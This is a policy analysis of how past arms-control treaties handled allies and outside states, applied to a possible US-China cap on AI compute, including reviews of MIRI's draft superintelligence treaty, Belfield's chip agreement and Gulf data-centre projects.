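In February 1983 the CIA (1983) thought the Soviet government might grudgingly accept a small deployment of American cruise missiles. Moscow could then demand extra Soviet launchers in return, arguing that the American missiles would add to the British and French ones. Andropov made two concessions that year without giving up the demand. According to Time, he became willing to count warheads instead of missiles. In August he offered to destroy the missiles he would withdraw, as Shultz explained in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*.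 The talks collapsed in November, when the American missiles began to arrive.

By 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet position had softened. The briefing in Holloway describes a Soviet zero option that let Britain and France keep their missiles but not add any. It gives two reasons for including the two countries at all. One was that NATO's Nuclear Planning Group planned the use of their weapons, although France took no part in that group. The other was that Soviet analysts expected the two countries' total of over 600 warheads to double within ten years.

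Another Soviet paper warned that if Gorbachev dropped even the demand for a freeze, NATO would lead by 2 to 1 in medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe by 1995. Britain and France would have 277 missiles and aircraft with 1,269 warheads, against 330 Soviet bombers with about 600. The paper recommended that each side keep 100 warheads on medium-range missiles in Europe instead of going to zero.

Gorbachev overruled opposition to leaving British and French forces out of a proposal to eliminate the missiles in Europe, an approach his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev had urged. He told the Politburo that if the Soviet Union refused to give ground even on some very important questions, it would lose the main thing and be drawn into an arms race it could not sustain. According to a Der Spiegel account that National Review reposted, he also said that Soviet leaders could no longer view security in purely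 arithmetical terms.

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, it became public that the Soviet Union was ready to drop its demand to count British and French missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* lists this among the major Soviet concessions at the summit, and Gorbachev confirmed it afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The demand could still have returned, because Soviet spokesmen said that a separate deal on medium-range missiles, without limits on strategic forces and missile defence, would bring back the old conditions (*Reykjavik and European Security*). In early 1987 Gorbachev agreed to a separate deal anyway, and the treaty he and Reagan signed that December put no limit on British, French or Chinese missiles.

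The Soviet Union got a treaty only after it stopped insisting on counting allies, although its analysts had not changed their minds about the arithmetic. In terms of the earlier model for a cap, Gorbachev decided that the benefit of stopping the race, s, outweighed the position he would lose to Britain and France. The Pershing missiles made that benefit larger, and he could accept the loss because Soviet long-range missiles could still reach London and Paris.

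### The conventional forces treaty and its adaptation

Both sides negotiating the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, wanted to count allies. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and guns in Europe than NATO, so equal ceilings for the two alliances would require the Pact to make much deeper cuts.

The text of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the 22 signatories by name in two groups, 16 in NATO and six in the Warsaw Pact. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each group could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Lower limits applied in smaller zones, down to 7,500 tanks in active units in central Europe, so neither alliance could mass its whole allowance along the front line.

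Another limit, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Letter of Transmittal* calls the "sufficiency rule", barred any one country from holding more than about a third of all the equipment in the area. For tanks that meant 13,300, or two thirds of its group's allowance. Only the Soviet Union had an army large enough for this to matter much, and the rule left at least 6,700 of the eastern group's tank allowance for its five allies.

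Members of each group agreed among themselves how to divide the rest. Once a group had used up its allowance, a country could raise its level only if another member of the group lowered its own. Each government was solely responsible for keeping to its level, so the United States was not accountable for the number of German tanks. The leader of a bloc therefore did not have to make promises for its allies, but 22 countries had to sign the treaty.

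The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) came into force, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Eight of its successor states took its place in the treaty, while the Baltic states stayed out, according to American Diplomacy's *CFE Will It Remain a Cornerstone of European Security* (2007). Between 1999 and 2004, all the former Soviet allies in the treaty joined NATO. The treaty still placed them in the eastern group, so Polish tanks counted against the eastern limit even after Poland joined NATO.

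The table shows how much this changed the balance. The rows for 1999 and 2007 add up the national ceilings that the parties negotiated in 1999.

| Battle tanks allowed | NATO members in the treaty | Opposing side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, group ceilings | 20,000 | 20,000 (Warsaw Pact) | 1 |
| Late 1999, after Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO | 19,096 | 6,350 (Russia) | 3.0 |
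| 2007, after Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia joined | 22,424 | 6,350 (Russia) | 3.5 |

This shift did not require anyone to build more tanks. The former Soviet allies kept their entitlement to 6,850 tanks when they changed sides, and the entitlement to another 6,800 passed from Moscow to the other Soviet successor states.

All 30 parties tried to fix the treaty in November 1999. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) removed the two groups and gave each country a national ceiling for the equipment it owned. Countries with territory in the area also got a territorial ceiling for all ground equipment on their soil, including that of foreign forces. Germany could own 3,444 tanks and have 4,704 on its territory, so if it used its full national allowance there, its allies could station 1,260. The United States could have 1,812 tanks in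 Europe, but they counted toward its hosts' territorial ceilings and required the hosts' explicit consent. A country could raise its ceiling only if another party lowered one, and that party no longer had to be an ally.

Limiting weapons by both owner and territory is like counting chips by both ownership and location. However, the territorial ceilings did not cover aircraft or helicopters, presumably because they can fly to another country within hours.

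The adapted treaty never came into force. Russia ratified it in 2004, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Would Re-Write or Kill CFE Treaty*. The 1990 version therefore stayed in force, with its two outdated groups. In July 2007 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, which meant Russia would stop hosting inspections, sharing data and accepting any limits.

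Loshchinin (2007), in *Letter Dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*, gave the UN disarmament conference in Geneva the Russian government's reasons for suspending the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Russia argued that the treaty assumed two opposed alliances, though one no longer existed, and that NATO's members, after enlargement, together exceeded the old limit for their group. Four new members, the Baltic states and Slovenia, had no limits. NATO (2007) called the decision deeply disappointing and said that 25 of the 30 parties had supported its proposals for a way forward. Russia left the treaty in 2023, and NATO members suspended it in 2023 and 2024, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a copy of a wiki article.

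It is hard to say how much counting by alliance contributed to Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty. The American Society of International Law's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* lists six reasons Russia gave, including NATO's failure to adjust the groups after it enlarged and the presence of American forces in Bulgaria and Romania. The dispute over Georgia and Moldova, which blocked the treaty's repair, had nothing to do with counting rules. Still, the groups gave Russia a fair complaint that national ceilings would have removed. Counting by alliance also worked well at first. According to the 1999 agreement, the parties had brought their combined forces below the original limits.

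### What a compute cap could borrow

The SALT compromise, in which allies affected the numbers but did not appear in the text, is the simplest to copy. In the earlier example, with 75 American units of compute, 15 Chinese and 10 held by an American ally, raising China's limit to 17 would bring the ratio of American and allied compute to Chinese compute from 5.67 back to 5. Chinese officials could say that the extra two units made up for the ally. American officials could deny this, but would then have to explain to Congress what they got in return for those units.

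Matching rights would work worse for compute than for submarines. Britain and France needed years to build a submarine, so Semenov's claim might never have come up in a five-year agreement, but an ally can add chips within months. Matching unit for unit would also change a lopsided ratio. If the ally bought 10 units and China added 10 in return, the ratio would fall from 5.67 to 3.8. China would need only about 1.8 units to keep it at 5.67, so a matching clause would have to be proportional.

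The INF treaty suggests that allies matter less when both parties accept the same absolute limit. That limit was zero, so Soviet and American negotiators no longer had a ratio to argue about, although British and French forces remained. A compute treaty could not reasonably limit national stocks of compute to zero, but it could ban both parties from training runs above a certain size, whatever their allies owned. An ally could still carry out a run above that size, and the parties would have to deal with that directly.

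The conventional forces treaty is a better guide to how allies should join a compute cap than to how the cap should divide the total. If allies signed and accepted their own national ceilings, changes of alliance would not make the treaty obsolete, though Chinese officials might still object to the new balance. The treaty's sufficiency rule, which limited any one country's share, would not fit. NATO wanted to stop one country from dominating the other alliance, whereas a compute cap would have to start with the United States dominating its own bloc. Under a bloc limit of 85 units, a leader restricted to two thirds would have to cut its compute from 75 to about 57, while its allies could expand from 10 to 28.

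### How chips differ from warheads

The case for counting allies is in one respect stronger for compute than it was for missiles. The best argument for leaving French submarines out of the American total was that an American president could not order them to fire. American companies, however, can quickly rent computing clusters in France without asking the French government.

The case for counting allies' chips is in one respect weaker than the case for counting their missiles. British missiles threatened Moscow whether or not Britain lent them to the United States, so the Soviet Union had reason to count them. A British chip that runs a hospital's software poses no comparable threat to China, but it starts to matter if an American developer can use it or if Britain trains a dangerous system of its own.

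Allies can also rent compute to the other side, a problem that negotiators never had to deal with for warheads. Tencent, for example, has a deal to rent chips from a cloud provider in Japan, a US ally. If a cap counted every chip in an allied country as American, China would have an incentive to rent more of them, because each would add to the American total while Chinese engineers used it. A bloc rule would therefore have to subtract the chips that the other side rents.

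The older treaties also gave governments more time. Under the adapted conventional forces treaty, a country had to give 90 days' notice before changing its ceiling. Foreign tanks on an exercise could push a country over its territorial ceiling for 42 days before the excess counted as a temporary deployment. A developer could rent a large cluster from an ally, finish a month-long training run and end the lease well before a 90-day notice period ended.

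Allied forces were easier to count than allied compute would be. Soviet and American officials disagreed about whether British and French submarines were relevant, but they largely agreed that there were nine. Governments owned the submarines, and satellites could observe the shipyards. Companies own most AI chips, so any treaty that counted allied compute would need laws in the allied countries requiring cloud providers to report their customers.

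Compute has more in common with the aircraft in the 1999 agreement than with its tanks. The negotiators limited how many aircraft each country owned, but not where they were. The government that owns an aircraft is normally the one that uses it, but chips are often used by someone other than their owner. The equivalent rule for chips would therefore limit how much compute each party's developers could use anywhere in the world, and providers would have to report every few days instead of once a year.

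## How treaties deal with states that stay outside

A country that never signs a cap has no duty to respect it. Governments that wanted limits anyway have tried matching outsiders' build-up, forbidding members to evade the limits through outsiders, bringing outsiders into the treaty, and putting those that stay out at a disadvantage.

### Matching rights

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. The three also agreed to dispose of nine battleships, five of them British, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but not the limits on smaller ships, so two large navies near Britain could build as many of these smaller ships as they liked.

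Negotiators dealt with this in Article 21, which Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, reproduces in full. A party that thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its national security had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why. It could then build that tonnage, and the other two could add a proportionate amount in the same categories.

A member could invoke the clause without proof, and nobody could veto its use. The clause preserved the ratio between the three members' fleets but let their total tonnage rise. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 150,000 tons of destroyers each and Japan 105,500. If France had built 15,000 tons and Britain had matched them, the Americans could have added another 15,000 and the Japanese 10,550. The three fleets could have grown by 40,550 tons in response to France's 15,000, although French destroyers were no danger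 to Japan. In 1936 Britain invoked the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

Britain and Germany took the opposite approach in June 1935. Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage and to keep to that ratio whatever other powers, such as France or the Soviet Union, built. Germany could invite Britain to re-examine the situation only if abnormal and exceptional construction elsewhere violently upset the naval balance.

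Third countries could still affect the German limit through Britain. If Japan had expanded its fleet and Britain had responded by building 100,000 tons, Germany's allowance would have risen by 35,000 tons. The agreement is poor evidence of how long such a ratio can last, because Hitler was rearming for war and renounced it in April 1939. Germany had laid down the battleship Gneisenau before the two governments signed, according to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog.

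In a later case, treaty members loosened their own limit because they could not see what an outsider was building. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan. It limited the size of ships and required each party to announce its building programme every year. If a party gave notice of a problem, all of them had to wait three months before departing from their programmes, and then had to state precisely what they would change, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. In 1938 the three governments raised the limit for a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000 because Japan refused to say how large its new ships were. Japan was in fact building much bigger ones, but the governments would have raised the limit even if it had been bluffing. The chips of a country outside a compute cap would be just as hard for other countries to count.

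### A matching rule for compute

Suppose the United States holds 75 units of compute, China 15 and third states 10, and a treaty freezes the American and Chinese totals. A clause that let the two parties match growth in third states would need a trigger, because someone in those states buys chips every week and the parties could otherwise claim constant increases. Under one simple rule, both parties could raise their limits once third states' combined compute passes the trigger, by the percentage that third states are over it. If the trigger is 20 units and third states reach 24, they are 20% over, so the American limit rises to 90 and the Chinese limit to 18, which keeps the ratio between them at 5 to 1.

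The table shows the result after five years if third states' compute grows by 20% a year, from 10 units to 24.9.

| Trigger | Third states pass it in | US limit after 5 years | Chinese limit after 5 years | World total | Third states' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Year 1 | 170 | 34 | 228 | 11% |
| 20 | Year 4 | 93 | 19 | 137 | 18% |
| 40 | Year 8 | 75 | 15 | 115 | 22% |

With the trigger at 11, the cap no longer holds, because third states have added 15 units, which has entitled the United States and China to add 114. A trigger of 40 preserves the cap but protects neither party, since third states could reach more than two and a half times China's limit before either was allowed to respond. A trigger of 20 looks like a reasonable compromise only because growth in the example is slow. If third states doubled their compute every year, they would pass all three triggers in little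 more than two years.

Third states might also respond to the parties' increases. Suppose they add 0.5% for every 1% that the parties add. An initial 10% rise abroad lets the parties add 10%, which leads to another 5% abroad, then 2.5%, and so on until the total rise abroad reaches about 20%. If third states matched the parties one for one, the rises would never stop. Third states could also end up adding less, because American and Chinese companies would be buying chips that might otherwise go abroad. If they added 0.5% less for every 1% the parties added, the initial 10% rise would settle at about 6.7%.

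The parties could slow the spiral by matching units instead of percentages. Suppose the trigger were 11 units and the parties could together add only as many units as third states held above that level, split 5 to 1. After five years the parties would hold 104 units instead of 204, still at a ratio of 5 to 1. Third states' share would rise to 19%, so each party would accept a somewhat weaker position in return for a cap that still had some effect.

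Basing the trigger on the largest single outsider, rather than on all outsiders combined, would also help. Ten countries with 2.5 units each worry the parties less than one country with 25, for the same reason that concentrated leakage made restraint more of a disadvantage in the earlier model. If the trigger were half of China's limit (7.5 units), ten small programmes could each grow to 2.5 units without loosening the cap. Countries could get round this trigger by pooling their chips, so the clause would have to count a joint project as one outsider.

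### Non-circumvention clauses

A party can also evade its own limits by arming an ally. To prevent this, the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 agreed in Article XVIII not to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship that could then join a foreign navy, according to a copy in the National Library of New Zealand. Article XVII barred a party at war from using warships that its shipyards were building for other countries. Without that rule, a government could have kept a reserve fleet in its own yards by recording the ships as foreign orders. An equivalent rule for compute would stop a government from seizing chips that its manufacturers had made for customers abroad.

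SALT II, the 1979 treaty meant to replace the SALT I freeze on missile launchers, had a much broader clause. In Article XII, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner", according to the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The article is one sentence long and does not define its terms. A side that suspected a breach could raise it in a joint commission, which had no power to impose a ruling.

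NATO members worried about what the clause might prevent. A joint draft of November 1975, held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had separate articles on non-circumvention and transfers. A ban on transfers would have been serious for Britain, which relied on American missiles for its nuclear submarines. By December 1977, European governments were worried that the agreement could deny them American cruise missile technology, according to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*.

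The final treaty had no separate article on transfers, and the Carter administration assured NATO that Article XII would not affect existing patterns of cooperation. In July 1979 the British government told the Commons it was satisfied that nuclear and conventional cooperation could continue (Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c189W* (1979)). A year later Washington agreed to sell Britain the Trident missile, so Article XII did not prevent even a very large transfer.

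Nobody tested the Soviet reading of the clause in a formal dispute over a ratified treaty. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II, which remained unratified, although he said the United States would comply with it (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*).

"Existing patterns" would be a weak standard for compute because the patterns change so quickly. If American companies supplied an ally with 2 units in the year before a cap and 6 in the year after, Chinese officials would call the extra 4 circumvention. American officials could answer that the trade had already been doubling every year, so 4 of the 6 were normal. A clause that listed the forbidden conduct would be easier to apply. The list could include running a training job abroad that the party could not legally run at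 home, or moving chips abroad and renting them back. It would miss some forms of evasion that a general clause would cover, but each side would know what it had promised.

### Widening the parties

The Washington treaty of 1922 left few outsiders to worry about because it bound the five largest naval powers. Germany was already limited by the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet Russia's fleet was in poor condition. The treaty capped each member's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy.

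The parties stopped their existing building programmes apart from a few listed ships. Britain, for example, could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each but had to dispose of four older ones when the new ships were finished, according to the text on ibiblio, an online library.

This treaty began with almost no outsiders, and it did limit the largest warships for more than a decade. But every additional member needed its own limit, and the limits amounted to a public ranking. French leaders resented getting the same limit as Italy, which had only one sea to defend. Japanese naval officers resented getting 60% of the American limit, although the United States had to divide its fleet between two oceans. When the powers tried to limit smaller ships in 1930, France and Italy refused the terms. In December 1934 Japan, which had one of the strongest navies in the world, gave notice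 that it would leave the Washington treaty.

Governments have had a similar argument over New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. From 2011 it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. The Trump administration wanted China to join the next agreement. China replied that its arsenal was far smaller and that the United States and Russia should cut theirs first. In 2020 Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States came down to the Chinese level. Russian officials said that if China had to join, Britain and France should too. President Putin mentioned the British and French weapons when he suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023.

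Each side wanted to include states friendly to the other. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of warhead stockpiles for January 2025 show the difference this makes.

| Who counts | American side | Russian side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two parties only | 3,700 | 4,309 | 0.86 |
| Britain and France added to the American side | 4,215 | 4,309 | 0.98 |
| China added to the Russian side | 3,700 | 4,909 | 0.75 |
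| All three added | 4,215 | 4,909 | 0.86 |

Adding China, Britain and France would have left the ratio unchanged. A deal would still not have been easy, because China is not bound to fight for Russia, and Britain and France had already refused in the 1980s to be counted with the United States. New START also limited deployed warheads rather than stockpiles. Still, the figures suggest that demands to widen a treaty are partly a dispute over which outsiders to add first. That dispute was unresolved when New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

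American and Chinese negotiators could have the same argument over compute. Washington might ask that a cap include Russia, while Beijing might ask for Britain, Japan and the Gulf states. A party that did not want a deal could block one by insisting that it include a country sure to refuse.

### An uncapped China and the end of the INF treaty

The INF treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not bind China, which built a large number of these missiles over the next three decades. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

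In October 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited every other country to give up such missiles, but none of the countries that mattered most accepted. Chinese leaders had little reason to accept, because they would have lost most of their missile force while the United States could still have launched similar weapons from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover.

When Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, he named China as well as Russia. His national security adviser, John Bolton, argued that a two-party treaty no longer suited a world in which other countries had the same missiles. But the formal case for leaving was that Russia had violated the treaty. American officials had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, and Russia denied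 it. NATO foreign ministers supported the accusation in December 2018. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019 and left that August. Within days, the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

Russia's alleged violation seems to have mattered more than China's missiles in the American decision to leave the treaty. Those missiles had been outside the limits for more than 30 years without causing an American withdrawal, and allies would probably not have supported one on those grounds alone. But China seems to have made Washington less interested in saving the treaty, since a government that saw the agreement as a handicap in Asia had less reason to spend years getting Russia back into compliance.

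Under a compute cap, growth in third states' compute might do similar damage, even if it were too small to make either party leave. It might make both parties less patient when inspectors found an unexplained cluster.

### Trade limits and rewards

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalized states that stayed outside by restricting trade with them. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect and stop exporting to them from 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it was meeting the limits was exempt.

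The parties also offered rewards for joining. Developing countries with low consumption could delay the main limits by ten years, and from 1990 a fund covered the cost of switching to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

Trade limits put more pressure on outside states as membership grows. In an invented example, a country saves 5 points a year by staying out but loses 0.1 points for each percentage point of the world market that members hold. It stays out while members hold less than 50% of the market and joins when they hold more. Its joining then increases the next country's loss from staying out. The United States and China hold 90% of the compute in the running example, so they would start well above 50% if their share of the chip trade were similar. But a threat to withhold chips is weak unless the main producers take part.

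Members could also restrict products, in this case by refusing to buy AI services from data centres in countries outside the treaty. A country outside could still build data centres for its own use, but it could not get rich by attracting the customers that members had turned away.

Other chemicals could replace the ones that the Montreal Protocol limited, so countries gave up relatively little by joining. Nothing yet replaces advanced chips for training large AI systems, so denying chips to outsiders is a stronger threat, but members also give up more by limiting their own use.

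The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 relies more on a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Exporters may supply nuclear material only under safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

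The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and most experts think it has kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Four failures in half a century is a good record for a treaty meant to slow the spread of weapons, but a single failure would defeat a cap meant to stop anybody from ever building a superintelligent AI system.

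### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts from that problem. The institute's researchers expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

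The draft therefore begins with the United States and China and aims for worldwide membership. The two governments would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. All major decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body running the inspections.

Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The upper threshold is low enough to rule out a run like the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, because developers have released many of them publicly and cannot recall them.

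Members would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the researchers' fairly optimistic assumptions, these chips could perform 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory where they could not do so would have to stop making AI chips.

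The low threshold greatly increases the number of outside states that could exceed it. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days. At the 2025 price they would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. Reaching 10^26 operations in the same time would take 100 times as many chips, so far fewer countries could exceed a limit set at that level.

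The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI performance by two thirds every year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods as well as large training runs. But the ban would bind only members, so a country outside the treaty could make the thresholds obsolete by publishing a better algorithm, even if it had hardly any chips. Estimates of leakage based on chip purchases would not show this effect.

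States that stayed outside would find it hard to get chips. Members would normally approve chip sales to each other and refuse sales to non-members. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the Council's consensus, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Outsiders could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, though the researchers mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

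If a country went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The draft bases this on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article covers self-defence against an armed attack, so many governments would dispute its use against a training run. Members would promise not to retaliate against each other for such action, but the country under attack would not have agreed to this and might have nuclear weapons.

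This is the most thorough published answer to leakage, but it depends on the parties being much more frightened of AI than they are now. The researchers accept that the political will does not exist and propose reaching the full agreement in stages. They estimate that a US–China cap with weaker enforcement could still gain perhaps two years, though the earlier catch-up formula gave about four.

### Belfield's chip agreement

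The 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, relies more on rewards. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT's rule on exports. A new international agency would set safety standards for developers of advanced AI and monitor whether countries enforced them. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the standards. A country that failed to meet them could regain access by improving its rules.

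The threat would cover a very small part of the chip trade. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. These chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Many steps of production have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporters control.

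The system would develop in four stages. Companies would first give each chip an identity number and report sales to a registry, which could start with reports from only six firms. Auditors would then check who held the chips, and manufacturers would later add security features such as location checks. Members would refuse chips to countries outside the system only in the last stage. The process could take a long time, as the IAEA took about 13 years from its founding to agree its standard form of inspections.

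Belfield thinks rivalry with the United States, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage would probably keep China out of his plan at first. In the institute's draft, by contrast, China enforces the rules alongside the United States. A US–China cap would need both Chinese enforcement and Belfield's allied suppliers. His plan sets no limit on anyone's total compute, so a country that met the standards could keep buying chips and add to the leakage from a cap.

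### Rules written by two powers

Countries outside the two leading powers have long objected that, in such arrangements, the strongest states write rules that preserve their own position. Indian governments refused to join the NPT on these grounds, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, described the treaty's division of the world as nuclear apartheid. Belfield expects critics to say the same of a chip agreement, which could look like an unfair and arrogant attempt to decide who may have a powerful technology.

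In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with developing countries participating fully. China signed that statement, so it would have to justify then forming a two-member council with the United States.

These governments would have many reasons to object to the institute's draft. For example, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a medical model with 5 × 10^22 operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, unless the technical body had made an exception for such work. Either inspector could refuse. Brazil could join the Council's discussions only if the United States and China invited it.

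Inspections would be unequal as well. Brazil could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site in Texas or Shenzhen, but the request would need consensus on the Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft borrows the idea, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its governing council vote to stop it.

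On the central limit, however, the draft treats countries more equally than the NPT does. Nobody, including the two powers that enforce the rule, may exceed 10^24 operations, whereas the NPT lets five countries keep their weapons while they negotiate. A cap on national stocks at a ratio of 75 to 15 would be harder to defend, since a country that joined with one unit might have to stay at one unit permanently. New members would probably ask for room to grow, as developing countries did under the Montreal Protocol, and any units they received would either reduce the leaders' shares or raise the world total.

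The researchers who wrote the draft want few governments to control changes, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. That is a fair reason to limit who sets the thresholds, which might need changing within days, but a much weaker reason to let the two largest holders of compute block inspections of themselves. They could give up that privilege without slowing decisions about the limits.

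## The Gulf states, the European Union and Russia

Governments that don't help negotiate a cap could still do a lot to strengthen or weaken it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building data centres that American companies are expected to fill. The European Union has few AI chips, but a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Russia has hardly any AI compute but more nuclear warheads than the United States.

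The earlier example gave the United States 75 units of compute, China 15 and everyone else 10. The same units can be used to compare the Gulf states, the European Union and Russia. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so one unit is about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the work. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises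 AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

Most of the campus is still only planned. At full size, it could hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. A B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so the campus would hold roughly 5.8 million H100-equivalents, twice ChinaTalk's estimate of what all of China could use in April 2026. At the same density, the first 200 megawatts would hold about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total.

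G42 would reportedly get a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE could import under the 2025 agreement, and American companies running data centres on the campus would get the rest. Even one year of G42's share could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 13 days, assuming 100,000 B200s running at 40% of full speed.

Some Emirati compute is in the United States. Core42, G42's cloud company, is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Whether a cap treats those chips as American or Emirati depends on whether it counts by location or by owner.

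### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, wants 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51% of Humain. The oil company Saudi Aramco bought the other 49% in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

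Humain has raised its 2027 target to 1.7 gigawatts. Its October 2026 agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, which is 5% of the target. The companies have not yet signed final terms for 70 of the 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American client.

Humain needs foreign customers. It plans to sign tenants before it builds and use their contracts to raise money, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The first tenant at its planned Red Sea campus is Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, which would take half of the 100 megawatts now under construction. Nebius will use the site to serve customers around the world, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. A cap that counted compute by location or ownership would assign none of this compute to the United States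 or China. A cap that counted by use might assign it to either, depending on who was renting the chips at the time.

### American licences

Both Gulf states buy their advanced chips from American companies and need Washington's permission to do so. In 2025 the Commerce Department approved the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It has since treated the two countries differently.

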